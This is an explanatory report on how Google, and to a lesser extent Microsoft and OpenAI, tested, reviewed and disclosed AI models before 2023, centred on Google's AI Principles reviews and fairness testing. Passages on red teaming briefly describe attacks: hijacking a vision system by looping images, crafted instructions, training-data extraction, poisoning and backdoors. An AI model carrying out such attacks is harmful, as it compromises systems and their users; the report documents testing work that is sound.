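# AI self-regulation at Google, Meta and OpenAI before 2023: internal testing, external testing and disclosure

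## What did self-regulation of AI consist of before 2023?

Self-regulation means rules and checks that a company or industry sets for itself and that no public authority enforces. Before 2023, most rules and checks on the release of artificial intelligence (AI) models were of this kind. A model is a trained program that can, for example, label photographs, hold a conversation or write text. Google, Meta (Facebook until October 2021) and OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, each decided for itself how to test its models, which outsiders could try them before launch, and how much to publish about the results.

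### The legal position

The European Union came closest to a binding law. In April 2021, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* set out a draft AI Act that sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A Commission draft has no legal force. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission: Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* explained that the European Parliament and the member states still had to consider it. They had not adopted it by the end of 2022.

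The United States had no statute on the release of models. *AI Watch*, a later survey by the law firm White & Case, lists no comprehensive federal legislation on AI development, only narrow laws, such as one that requires a review of AI in aviation. Senators introduced a new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in February 2022, but Congress did not pass it.

Some general laws applied to AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) noted that the EU's data protection regulation penalises developers that protect privacy badly or give people no recourse against automated decisions. But no EU or US federal authority could require a company to test a general-purpose model before releasing it, or to show anyone the results.

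### What pushed the companies to act

Some of the pressure came from public embarrassment. In 2015 Google's new Photos app tagged a picture of a Black couple as "gorillas". Jacky Alcine, a software developer who was in the picture, alerted Google, which apologised and promised fixes, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, and within days the company's head of research apologised for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

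In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google then decided to let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

During the protests, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles, as Fortune (2018) reported in April. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, saw the episode as a sign that Google's employees could influence its priorities, but thought it unclear whether the principles could be used to hold the company to account.

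The dates only partly support the idea that these episodes prompted all the self-regulation that followed. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the company's first user research on algorithmic fairness to 2014, a year before the Photos error, and the start of work on an ethical charter to 2017, before the Maven letter. If Google's own dates are right, the scandals sped up work that had already begun, and perhaps gave it more authority inside the company. The evidence of a link is even weaker for Tay. Microsoft founded a team to attack its own AI systems two years after Tay, but its account of the team does not mention the chatbot.

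### Testing by staff, testing by guests, and disclosure

Internal testing is testing by a company's own staff. They can examine training data and source code that outsiders don't see, months before a launch. The weakness of internal testing is that the testers report to the managers who make the final decision.

In invited external testing, a company gives outsiders access to its system on terms it sets. Brundage and colleagues observed that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. The terms matter because the company can choose which version the testers see, how long they have with it and what they may say afterwards.

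Partial disclosure means the company publishes some of what it knows about a model, in a form it chooses. A common form is the model card, a short public document that describes a model's intended use, measured performance and known limits. Readers can learn a lot from a model card, but they cannot know what the company left out.

Outsiders also tested products without the companies' permission. These audits are a useful comparison with self-regulation because the company controls neither the method nor the publication of the results. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues credited investigative journalists and civil society groups with a key role in exposing bias in AI systems already in use.

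### Red teaming, from war games to AI

Much of the testing was called red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can find and reduce its faults. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red side stood for the Soviet Union.

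Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army developed a different version at Fort Leavenworth, where it taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. By the time AI companies adopted the term, it could mean either attacking a finished system or questioning whether a plan made sense.

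AI companies mostly adopted the narrower meaning of red teaming, and Majumdar and colleagues think something was lost as a result. They think a red team should start work when a project is only an idea, and ask whether AI is needed at all and who might suffer if the product succeeds. Testers who start when a product is nearly ready can still ask for a filter, but the company will find it much harder to accept a recommendation to drop the product, because it has already spent the money and perhaps announced a release date.

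Microsoft's AI red team, which the company says it founded in 2018, is an example of the security variant. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) describes one of its exercises. Amanda Minnich, a member of the team, received only one block of code and had to break into a machine learning system that a Microsoft partner operated. She tried to confuse the system with a single image and then with several. She finally gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images on a loop.

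Her colleagues checked whether a model would reveal private training data, whether someone could steal the model, and whether the ordinary software around it had security flaws. A typical project took six weeks to three months. A board of Microsoft executives oversaw the team.

Testing of this sort has a clear result, because the attacker either gets in or does not. To test for stereotypes or harmful advice, somebody must first decide what counts as a failure and for whom. Microsoft later widened its red teaming to include harmful content and failures that ordinary users might run into by accident. It reports that dozens of its experts spent hundreds of hours looking for such faults before it released its Bing chatbot in 2023.

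Red teaming has continued at Microsoft, whose testers had examined more than 100 products by January 2025, according to the company's paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming works.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) gave some of the reasons for that scepticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They surveyed industry cases and the research literature, and found significant open questions about what "red teaming" means. They argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display of protection without actual protection. They also allowed that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors. Outsiders would find such effective use hard to distinguish from security theater.

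### Attempts at shared rules

Each company could write its own rules, but a careful company risked falling behind less careful competitors, so there was some interest in common standards. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, gave companies and other organisations a forum to discuss them. By 2020 it was also building a database of AI incidents, cases in which AI had caused harm. Volunteers and contractors filled the pilot version from publicly available information, so it could not include incidents that companies knew about but had not disclosed.

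Brundage and colleagues made the fullest proposal in April 2020. The 59 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google as well as academics. They noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders could seldom check whether a company followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people could test against evidence. They pointed out that passengers trust an aeroplane because of the laws, institutions and technologies behind it, rather than the manufacturer's assurances that it cares about safety.

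The group made ten recommendations. Some concerned software and hardware, such as better records of how a system behaves and public funding so that academics could afford the computing power to check companies' claims. Four concerned institutions:

- a task force to work out how independent auditing could operate and who would pay for it;
- red teaming by developers, with the methods shared between them;
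- bounties, or cash rewards, for outsiders who find bias or safety faults;
- more sharing of information about incidents.

The group acknowledged that companies would hesitate to report their own failures, because a developer that does so bears the bad publicity alone while others also learn from it. By default, developers therefore have reason to report mainly their successes. The group also described four forms that auditing might take, ranging from an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions to internal auditing followed by publication of some of the results. What the companies practised before 2023 was closest to internal auditing with partial publication, the weakest of the four. The group regarded private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

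Companies put some of this into practice. In 2021, Twitter ran what Tech Brew called the first bug bounty for AI bias, though it is unclear whether the 2020 proposal prompted it.

In June 2022 the language model developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They recommended that providers publish rules of use and enforce them, for instance by filtering content, limiting the rate of requests, monitoring for unusual activity and approving each customer's application before it goes live. They also recommended that providers evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

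The three companies called these practices preliminary and expected them to change. The statement contains no deadline, no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty. It recommends "comprehensive model evaluation" but does not call for anyone outside the company to take part. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, another AI developer, provided messages of support, but none of them committed in those messages to adopting the practices. Meta provided no message. Percy Liang of Stanford University also commended the effort, but said that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result, and that more voices from academia and civil society needed to join.

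### How to tell whether a test changed a decision

In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin (2023), head of public policy at Mozilla, argued that companies are very likely to break voluntary promises when there are no penalties and no watchdog. She was writing about commitments companies later made to the White House, and her evidence was the history of the internet and social media. Her argument makes it reasonable to expect little from the earlier voluntary measures too, but confirming this would require looking at what companies did with their findings.

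A decision outcome is what followed from a test, and there are four:

- Launch stopped or delayed. The company withholds the product or ships it later than planned.
- Access restricted. The company releases the product to some users only, or for some uses only.
- Product modified. The company changes the product, for example by adding a filter or retraining the model on better data.
- Finding only documented. The company records the fault, publicly or internally, and leaves the product as it was.

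The order is not a ranking of merit, since a minor fault may need only a small repair, and an accurate warning has some value to users even when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its testers raise, but they ask for a process for tracking findings, setting priorities, making repairs and confirming that the repairs cause no new problems. They say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without such a process.

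An outcome that follows a test may still have some other cause, and three questions help to sort the cases.

A finding can only have prompted a decision if it came first, so checking the dates rules out some claims of influence. In the Photos case, Google acted after Alcine complained. But the Maven protests cannot have prompted Google to start work on its ethical charter if that work began in 2017, before the protests.

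Microsoft says its red team's findings shaped the safeguards in the Bing chatbot before release. Google says an internal committee rejected products for judging creditworthiness because they might treat people unfairly. Both statements may well be accurate, but each company is the only source for its own claim and benefits from being believed. A claim that testing or review affected a product deserves more weight when a tester, a former employee or an internal document confirms it. Google and Microsoft also declined to tell Tech Brew what share of their projects went through red teaming, so a few good examples don't show what usually happened.

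Whether the company would probably have done the same anyway is always a judgement, because no one can rerun the decision. It helps to ask what the company gave up, whether it had already planned the step, and whether journalists, customers or staff were pressing for it at the same time.

Maven is an example, although the pressure came from a protest rather than a test. Greene told her staff that the contract had always been for 18 months, so it would have expired in March 2019 even without the protest. But she had been pushing hard to win government customers, and her division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon contract when she announced that Maven would not be renewed, as Fortune reported. The protest therefore probably explains why Google did not renew the contract, but it had little to do with when the contract expired.

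## How did Google's internal review and testing work?

When Google announced its AI Principles in June 2018, it also founded a central team, Responsible Innovation, to put them into practice. The team began with about half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021 hundreds of staff from dozens of teams took some part in the work, by Google's own count.

### The AI Principles

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* contains the full text, which has seven objectives and four excluded applications. The objectives are that AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, meet safety standards in its design and testing, be accountable to people, protect privacy, uphold high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these principles. Google also undertook not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

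- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The exclusions left Google room for judgment. Under the first, Google could still pursue a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion depended on what counts as a product's principal purpose, and the surveillance exclusion depended on norms about which governments disagree.

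The objectives can also conflict. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) gives the example of a company that wants to collect as little personal data as possible and also wants its products to treat every group fairly. Testing whether a product works equally well for a religious minority requires knowing which users belong to it.

In December 2018 Google said it had kept the Principles "intentionally high-level" so that they would stay usable as technology and circumstances changed. That is reasonable for a charter, but it leaves most of the decision to whoever interprets the text.

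### Who did the reviewing

Google described its system in 2021 as having three tiers. The first was the product teams, which included specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse of a product). These specialists were supposed to notice problems during ordinary development.

The second tier consisted of review bodies. The Responsible Innovation team served the whole company, and its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some part-time. A few parts of Google also had their own committees. For example, Google created a Health Ethics Committee in 2020 with members from clinical medicine, bioethics, law and business.

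Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two committees. One examined products under development. It assessed the possible benefits and harms under each of the Principles, discussed them in a live meeting and wrote a plan of changes. The other examined early-stage deals with customers who wanted custom AI. Its members were four senior executives, who all had to agree or pass the case upwards.

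The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives from product, research and business, was the highest level of review. It handled the hardest cases and those likely to set a precedent, and it made policies covering several products. Its members could therefore bind the whole company, which a team of ethicists could not do alone, but they were also among the people responsible for Google's commercial results.

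In December 2018, Google promised an external advisory group to complement its internal reviewers. In 2019 it announced an eight-member council that was to meet four times that year. The council's topics included military uses of AI, how AI could help authoritarian states, and algorithms that produce unequal results for different groups. Several members drew controversy almost immediately. Google cancelled the council after just over a week, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

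The three tiers that Google described two years later included no permanent group of outsiders. Reviewers could still consult outside experts on particular cases, and they commissioned the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights risks of a tool that recognises celebrities. Google chose when to ask for such advice, whereas a council that met on a fixed schedule might have raised subjects that Google had not asked about.

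### From a request to a decision

Any Google employee could request an AI Principles review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea, usually through an internal website. Reviewers also looked through the company's upcoming research, products and customer deals for risky projects that nobody had submitted.

A reviewer first worked out which of the Principles applied, then looked for similar cases Google had already decided. Google's one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares this to case law. The central team kept a library of past decisions, and employees on an ethics fellowship added fictional cases on topics such as faked videos. Such a library helps reviewers treat similar cases consistently, but an early mistake can become a precedent. Google said it revisited the cases regularly.

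Reviewers then analyzed benefits and harms, with help from specialists in privacy, security or fairness. They could recommend technical tests and propose safeguards, and the product team adjusted its plans. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a fairly simple case. Researchers had built a dataset of translated Wikipedia biographies to measure gender errors in machine translation, and they asked for a review and a fairness test. The reviewers and testers looked at why the researchers had chosen biographies, whether the dataset represented men and women equally, and how it handled names from outside the West. They recommended that the researchers publish a data card, a structured document on how they had made and tested the dataset.

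In 2018 Google had described its reviewers as weighing the scale, severity and likelihood of best and worst cases. In 2022 it adopted an updated framework with a more explicit definition, under which risk is a function of the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. In simple form:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

An example with an invented app, scales and numbers shows how such a score would rank two risks. A team has built an app that describes photographs aloud to blind people. Reviewers rate the magnitude of each harm from 1 to 10. They also estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that the released app will have the fault, and how many times a month users would then run into it.

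| Invented risk | Magnitude | Likelihood | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app misreads the dose on a medicine label | 8 | 0.3 | 5 | 12 |
| The app describes female doctors as nurses | 3 | 0.8 | 20 | 48 |

The stereotype scores four times as high as the misread label, so the reviewers would deal with it first, even though a wrong dose does far more damage each time. A reviewer might object that a wrong dose can kill, and that a scale ending at 10 is too short to reflect this. If the magnitude of that harm were 80, its score would be 120 and it would rank above the stereotype. The ranking depends almost entirely on how people rate very different harms on one scale.

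Google used a taxonomy of harms, based on outside research and hundreds of its own earlier analyses, to try to make those ratings more consistent. It called the risk before any safeguards "inherent risk." In the invented case, the app could refuse to read medicine labels, which would bring the first score close to zero but make the app less useful to the people who need it.

Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of a tool that helps specialists diagnose disease, where reviewers have to weigh concerns about fairness or privacy against the harm to patients who would go without it. This comparison is legitimate, and doctors routinely make similar ones. But it also gives product teams an argument for launching almost any product, because most products have some benefit that a delay would postpone.

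At the end of a review, the reviewers gave launch guidance. In 2022 Google listed three possible verdicts, depending on the product area: approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. The list didn't include outright refusal, but under the one-page outline reviewers can decide against an application. If a decision could affect several products, it went to the senior executives, who could order large changes or stop the project. Managers signed off the agreed safeguards, which then became part of the product's development plan.

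By December 2022 Google also scored products' readiness for release in several categories. Engineers had to reach 100 per cent in some of them, such as child safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

Reviewers needed more detailed guidance for the vaguer exclusions. In 2022 they were trying out a procedure for surveillance, developed with Google's human rights staff and Business for Social Responsibility. Reviewers first asked what the technology would do, for example whether it would watch particular people or everyone, and then whether the user would be a government, a company or an individual. Finally, they chose safeguards, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. Any acceptable use also had to be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate. These four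 tests come from human rights practice and gave reviewers firmer criteria than "internationally accepted norms".

### How a fairness test worked

Reviews consisted mostly of documents and discussion. The Responsible Innovation team did hands-on testing through a programme called ProFair (proactive algorithmic product fairness testing). Anne Peckham, ProFair's programme manager, explained its steps to Tech Brew in 2022.

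The testers first considered what the product was for, who would use it (including people it was not intended for) and what might be unfair about it. They then designed a test around sensitive characteristics such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. For a model that labels images, they might check whether it performed equally well on different skin tones.

The testers then gathered data. They might write an adversarial dataset, a collection of inputs they expected to cause trouble. Sometimes they also met for a live session and tried to break the product together. When one tester saw a worrying result, another tried to reproduce it in a different way to check whether it was a fluke.

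Finally, the testers evaluated the results and worked on remedies with the team that had submitted the product. They might recommend more representative training data, clearer controls for users, a focus group, or a model card that explained the intended use and the fairness test. A project typically took one and a half to three months. Three ProFair staff members told Google's company blog that its analysts tried to start well before the launch date. The analysts also taught product teams to run tests themselves.

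Google has published a simplified version of the method in an online lesson, *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*. The lesson walks through a test of WikiDialog, a dataset of 11 million conversations in which a model generated questions to go with Wikipedia text. There are too many conversations to read, so the lesson uses a sample of 1,115 and a list of sensitive terms.

A search for single terms returns too many matches, since most sentences that mention women or Muslims are harmless. The lesson therefore searches for combinations, such as a word for an ethnic group together with a negative adjective. It also ignores any sensitive word that was already in the Wikipedia text, because the aim is to find what the model added. The learner then reads the first eight matches and considers whether a generated question in each perpetuates unfair bias. The lesson explains how all eight might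 do so. One match includes a generated question about whether a person thought that African Americans were lazy. The lesson suggests deleting the conversations that contain such combinations.

The method is a sensible way to find some bad examples quickly, but it can find only bias that involves a word on the list. The lesson includes a story from a text game in which the bias would be hard to detect because there are "no obvious bad words to filter". According to the lesson, the list of sensitive characteristics is also centred on the United States and may miss unfairness elsewhere. In a full ProFair test, the live session could partly make up for these gaps, since people can follow up a suspicious answer that no word list would catch.

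Google's volunteer advisers also partly addressed the American bias. They came from offices around the world, and Google especially recruited people whose points of view were uncommon in the technology industry. Their number rose from 75 at the end of 2021 to 423 in 2022, in 98 offices. They worked with the ProFair staff to test products for fairness and human rights problems. This was a "20%" project, so employees could spend up to one day a week on it with a manager's approval. Even if all 423 used the full day, their time would equal about 85 full-time jobs.

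### Testing against attackers

ProFair testers looked for products that treated people unfairly, while Google's AI Red Team tried to break into AI systems. The team's hackers played the part of attackers such as criminals, foreign governments, political activists and malicious employees. Google made the team public in July 2023, in a blog post and a report on its methods.

Some of the team's attacks use carefully worded instructions to make a model misbehave, and others try to extract private data it was trained on. Some happen earlier, such as adding corrupted examples to the training data or hiding a "backdoor" in the model that an attacker can use later. The team takes attacks from published research and tries them on real products. Google reported that ordinary security measures, such as restricting access to a model, prevent many of these attacks, but that some have no simple fix.

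Google's general Red Team had existed for more than a decade by then. The post gives no founding date for the AI Red Team and no example of a product the team changed. The post is therefore rather weak evidence of how much security testing Google's AI models received before 2023, though it is good evidence of what the team did that year.

### A fuller procedure on paper

Some of Google's researchers wanted more thorough internal testing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposed auditing a product from the first plan to the decision on launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, but they illustrated the audit with a fictional consulting company rather than recording Google's practice. One of the company's two invented clients ran photo booths and wanted a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wanted software to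 screen for child abuse.

The audit has five stages.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles they will judge it by. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with contributions from independent experts and marginalised groups. For the photo booth, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer, while for the screening tool it is the death of a child or the needless separation of a family.

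In the **mapping** stage, the auditors find out who is building which part and interview them. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering in which people list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. Possible harms from the photo booth start to appear at this stage, because a smile detector may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

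**Artifact collection.** The auditors gather the documents that should already exist, such as model cards and descriptions of the training data. If some are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them or do so themselves. The smile detector's training photographs are fairly balanced between men and women, but 78 per cent of the people in them are 45 or younger.

During testing, the auditors try inputs designed to expose the failures on their list. They then combine each risk's likelihood and severity to rate it high, medium or low, much as in Google's later formula.

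**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix any problems. The photo booth can go ahead after it is trained on more varied faces, with the smile trigger switched off unless the customer chooses it. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

The auditors also compile a "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to document how they designed a product and controlled its risks. Someone could later use the file to reconstruct who decided what, and on what evidence. Raji and colleagues hoped that outside auditors could use some of the documents too. Google's annual reports contain short accounts of selected reviews. These are much easier to read than a full file, but outsiders cannot use them to check the reasoning.

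Raji and colleagues argued for internal audits because of the access employees have. They acknowledged that a proper audit is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and that this conflicts with the usual pace of AI development.

They also acknowledged that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation, because the auditors share the company's interests. Internal audits control risk in aviation and finance, but there they are one part of a larger system of checks that includes regulators.

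The paper does not specify how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be before auditors accept it. Raji and colleagues thought that the field could develop such thresholds, as safety engineers have done. They also did not address how a company should choose which systems to audit. At Google, that choice largely determined how much the review system could achieve.

### Which projects went through review

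Google reported more than 100 reviews in the six months to December 2018, or about four a week. It then reported "hundreds" of projects in the first year, "hundreds" again in its 2020 update, and "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. Review therefore appears to have been a regular practice. Google did not publish its total number of AI projects alongside these figures, so they can't be used to calculate what proportion was reviewed. The figures also don't distinguish a brief consultation on a research paper from months of work on a major product.

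Review seems to have been voluntary for most teams. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research on subjects such as biometrics or children, which required a "sensitive topics" review. An unnamed former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* similarly said that reviewers could ask to have a product tested, but the product team could refuse.

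Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI division, a research organisation separate from the Responsible Innovation team. He said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that other parts of Google had no obligation to get ethics reviews from his division, so his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would make their products better. If they failed, he said, the product went ahead without a review. He named YouTube and Safe Search as teams that did ask for reviews, but thought they were exceptions.

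Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and Lemoine was describing a different group, but Google's own wording fits what they said. In 2021 Google wrote that the central team was "available to support" others and that employees "are encouraged to engage" with the review process. In 2022 it wrote that teams from Search, Ads, YouTube and the Assistant had "requested" reviews. By contrast, Google's Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects for privacy concerns.

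Reviewers also searched for risky projects themselves and could catch some that nobody had submitted, though it is unclear how often this happened or whether a team could refuse review. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council ruled that Google should launch no large language model, the type of system behind modern chatbots, without a full AI Principles review. On paper, this made review compulsory for the products that mattered most by the end of 2022.

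Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on Google's ethical AI team, described the company's mandatory approval process for research papers as "arbitrary", because a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. Google said in its 2021 update that it had made the process more consistent and transparent. When Tech Brew asked in June 2022 whether anything had changed, the company declined to say.

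Google would not tell Tech Brew what share of its projects it tested or what criteria it used to choose them. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers saw the riskiest products or mainly those whose teams were willing to cooperate. A voluntary system tends to reach the cooperative teams, because teams that expect bad results or face a deadline have the most reason not to ask for testing.

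Google continued the reviews in 2023, conducting more than 500, including reviews of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop's summary of press reports from early 2024. Jen Gennai, who founded the team that conducted the reviews, left her post as its leader in early 2024, and Google moved 90 per cent of the staff to its trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

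## Did Google's internal testing change what it launched?

Google's reviewers stopped or narrowed several AI products between 2018 and 2022, including one in a market the company expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. In March 2023 some of them judged that the chatbot Bard was not ready, and Google launched it anyway. In most of the earlier cases, the reviewers were discussing a proposal and had no finished product to test. The effect of hands-on testing is easiest to see in the image generators Imagen and Parti.

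### Face recognition

In 2018 product reviewers at Google Cloud proposed not to offer a general-purpose face recognition API (application programming interface) until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. Such an API would let a customer's software send Google a photograph of anyone and look for a match in a collection of known faces. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a committee of senior executives, agreed and advised the team to work on narrower products, as Google recounted in 2021.

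Google announced on 13 December 2018 that it would hold off on selling facial recognition technology, near the end of a blog post about its AI projects in Asia. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported the news the same day. The decision stopped a launch and meant giving up some business, since Google noted that other companies did sell such services. Google still stood by the decision in its 2021 account.

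The cause of the decision is less clear. Google attributed it to open questions of technology and policy, not to a test result. The decision also came in the year of the Maven protest and the AI Principles, when executives had other reasons to be wary of a product so useful for surveillance. The reviewers may have persuaded the executives or simply proposed what the executives already wanted.

### Celebrity Recognition

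One narrower product was Celebrity Recognition, which finds famous people in film and television footage. A studio could use it to search its archive for every scene with a particular actor. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) assessed the tool for human rights risks before the launch.

BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) pointed out that celebrities can face far more harassment and hate speech than most private people, especially when fame is combined with a characteristic such as religion or sexuality. "Celebrity" also has no agreed definition, so the database might include children or people who had never consented. A customer might also run the tool on closed-circuit television instead of films.

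BSR made a recommendation for each problem, and its summary includes Google's response to most of them.

| BSR's recommendation | Google's stated plan |
|---|---|
| Limit the material that customers may analyse | Allow only professionally filmed media that the customer owns or has consent to use |
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention |
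| Let celebrities opt out | Let them request removal from the database |
| Decide which customers may buy the tool | Approve only entertainment, media and sports companies that declare a permitted use |
| Talk to customers regularly about real uses and possible misuse, and train them | None given |

The last recommendation matters because Google could see little of what customers did with the tool, which made the contract terms difficult to enforce.

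Google restricted access to the product and modified it. There is fairly good evidence that the assessment contributed to these decisions. BSR wrote that Google had built BSR's recommendations into key parts of the product, and Google Cloud said BSR had played an essential role in shaping the tool and the policies around it. Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. Google's *Respecting rights* added that the exercise had encouraged the company's product managers to think about such problems in a new way.

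The council had already recommended narrow products in 2018, so BSR probably deserves credit for details such as the opt-out and the definition of a celebrity, but not for the decision to build a narrow product.

BSR did not assess the tool's accuracy, which Google reviewed separately. This is a gap because BSR warned that such a product might identify people of some races more accurately than others. It also warned that customers Google turned away could buy a similar tool from a company with fewer controls.

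### Credit scoring

Google had been concerned since 2017 that software for judging creditworthiness might treat some groups unfairly. According to Google, its Cloud product committee decided in 2019 not to build such a product and reached the same conclusion when it reconsidered in mid-2020. Customers kept asking for one, and in September 2020 a financial firm requested custom AI to help it decide whom to lend to. That request went to the committee that reviewed deals, known inside the company as Lemonaid.

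Google Cloud had strong commercial reasons to accept, since it already served several large banks and wanted a foothold in a credit-scoring market that it thought could reach billions of dollars a year. After weeks of discussion, the committee voted unanimously against the project in October, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021). The committee concluded that the system would have to learn from past data and might therefore repeat past discrimination.

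Suppose a bank's loan officers refused most applicants from a district where a racial minority lives, whatever their income. A model trained on those decisions will learn that an address in the district predicts a refusal. Deleting race from the data would not prevent this, because the address carries much of the same information.

Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year. This time it also adopted a policy of declining all creditworthiness deals until research on unfair bias had caught up. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," it wrote to staff. The policy was still in force at the end of 2021.

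Google stopped this launch too, and the evidence is stronger than it is for face recognition. Much of the detail comes from Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both of Google Cloud's ethics committees, but Reuters also quoted the written policy. Google turned down several paying customers, and the press did not report the refusals for almost a year, so publicity was probably not the main motive.

Some of the details are not quite consistent. Reuters described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, but later that year Google described a deal committee of four senior executives. Google also wrote that it had decided not to pursue "many" of the credit projects that customers proposed, which may mean that some went ahead before the pause.

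### Emotions and voices

In 2020, the senior council held back new services that read emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. Google Cloud's product committee, known as Iced Tea, then blocked a plan to add 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, to an image analysis tool.

The tool had sorted photographs by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. The council's objection applies to these four emotions too, but Google was still offering them in September 2021 while the committee considered whether to drop them. Google had stopped the launch of the 13 new emotions but had so far only documented the problem with the four old ones, presumably because it's easier to refuse a feature that nobody uses yet than to take one away from customers.

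Google's review of synthetic speech led to a modified product and restricted access to the models. Google reported in 2020 that reviewers had approved the technology for its own products, with user consent and with privacy and security measures on the device. They refused to let researchers publish the underlying models because they feared that someone might use them to imitate a real person's voice.

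Google chose which of its refusals to describe, and it reported in 2022 that most reviews ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. Reviews of datasets and models consistently led to a published data card or model card. A typical review therefore led to some changes or a document, and the product went ahead.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Two months after the Lemonaid vote, Google lost one of the two leaders of its ethical AI research team. The team was supposed to help make Google's AI fairer, including by criticising it, though its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, did not run the AI Principles reviews.

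*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a last-minute video meeting in late November 2020 in which Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. The order left Gebru in tears. She had written the paper with Mitchell and others.

Gebru said that Google then fired her. Google said that she had set conditions for staying, which it would not meet, and that it had therefore accepted her resignation. It also said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet its standard for publication.

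Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, accusing her of breaking its security rules by copying confidential files out of the company. But more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that both women were pushed out over a dispute about fairness in Google's AI research, according to the reprint in Insurance Journal.

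Google referred to the episode in its 2021 progress update, saying only that "a prominent researcher left". It said that human resources specialists would now review certain sensitive departures, and that it had since brought dozens of teams working on responsible AI into one organisation. Marian Croak, who led the organisation, promised to double the size of the ethics team.

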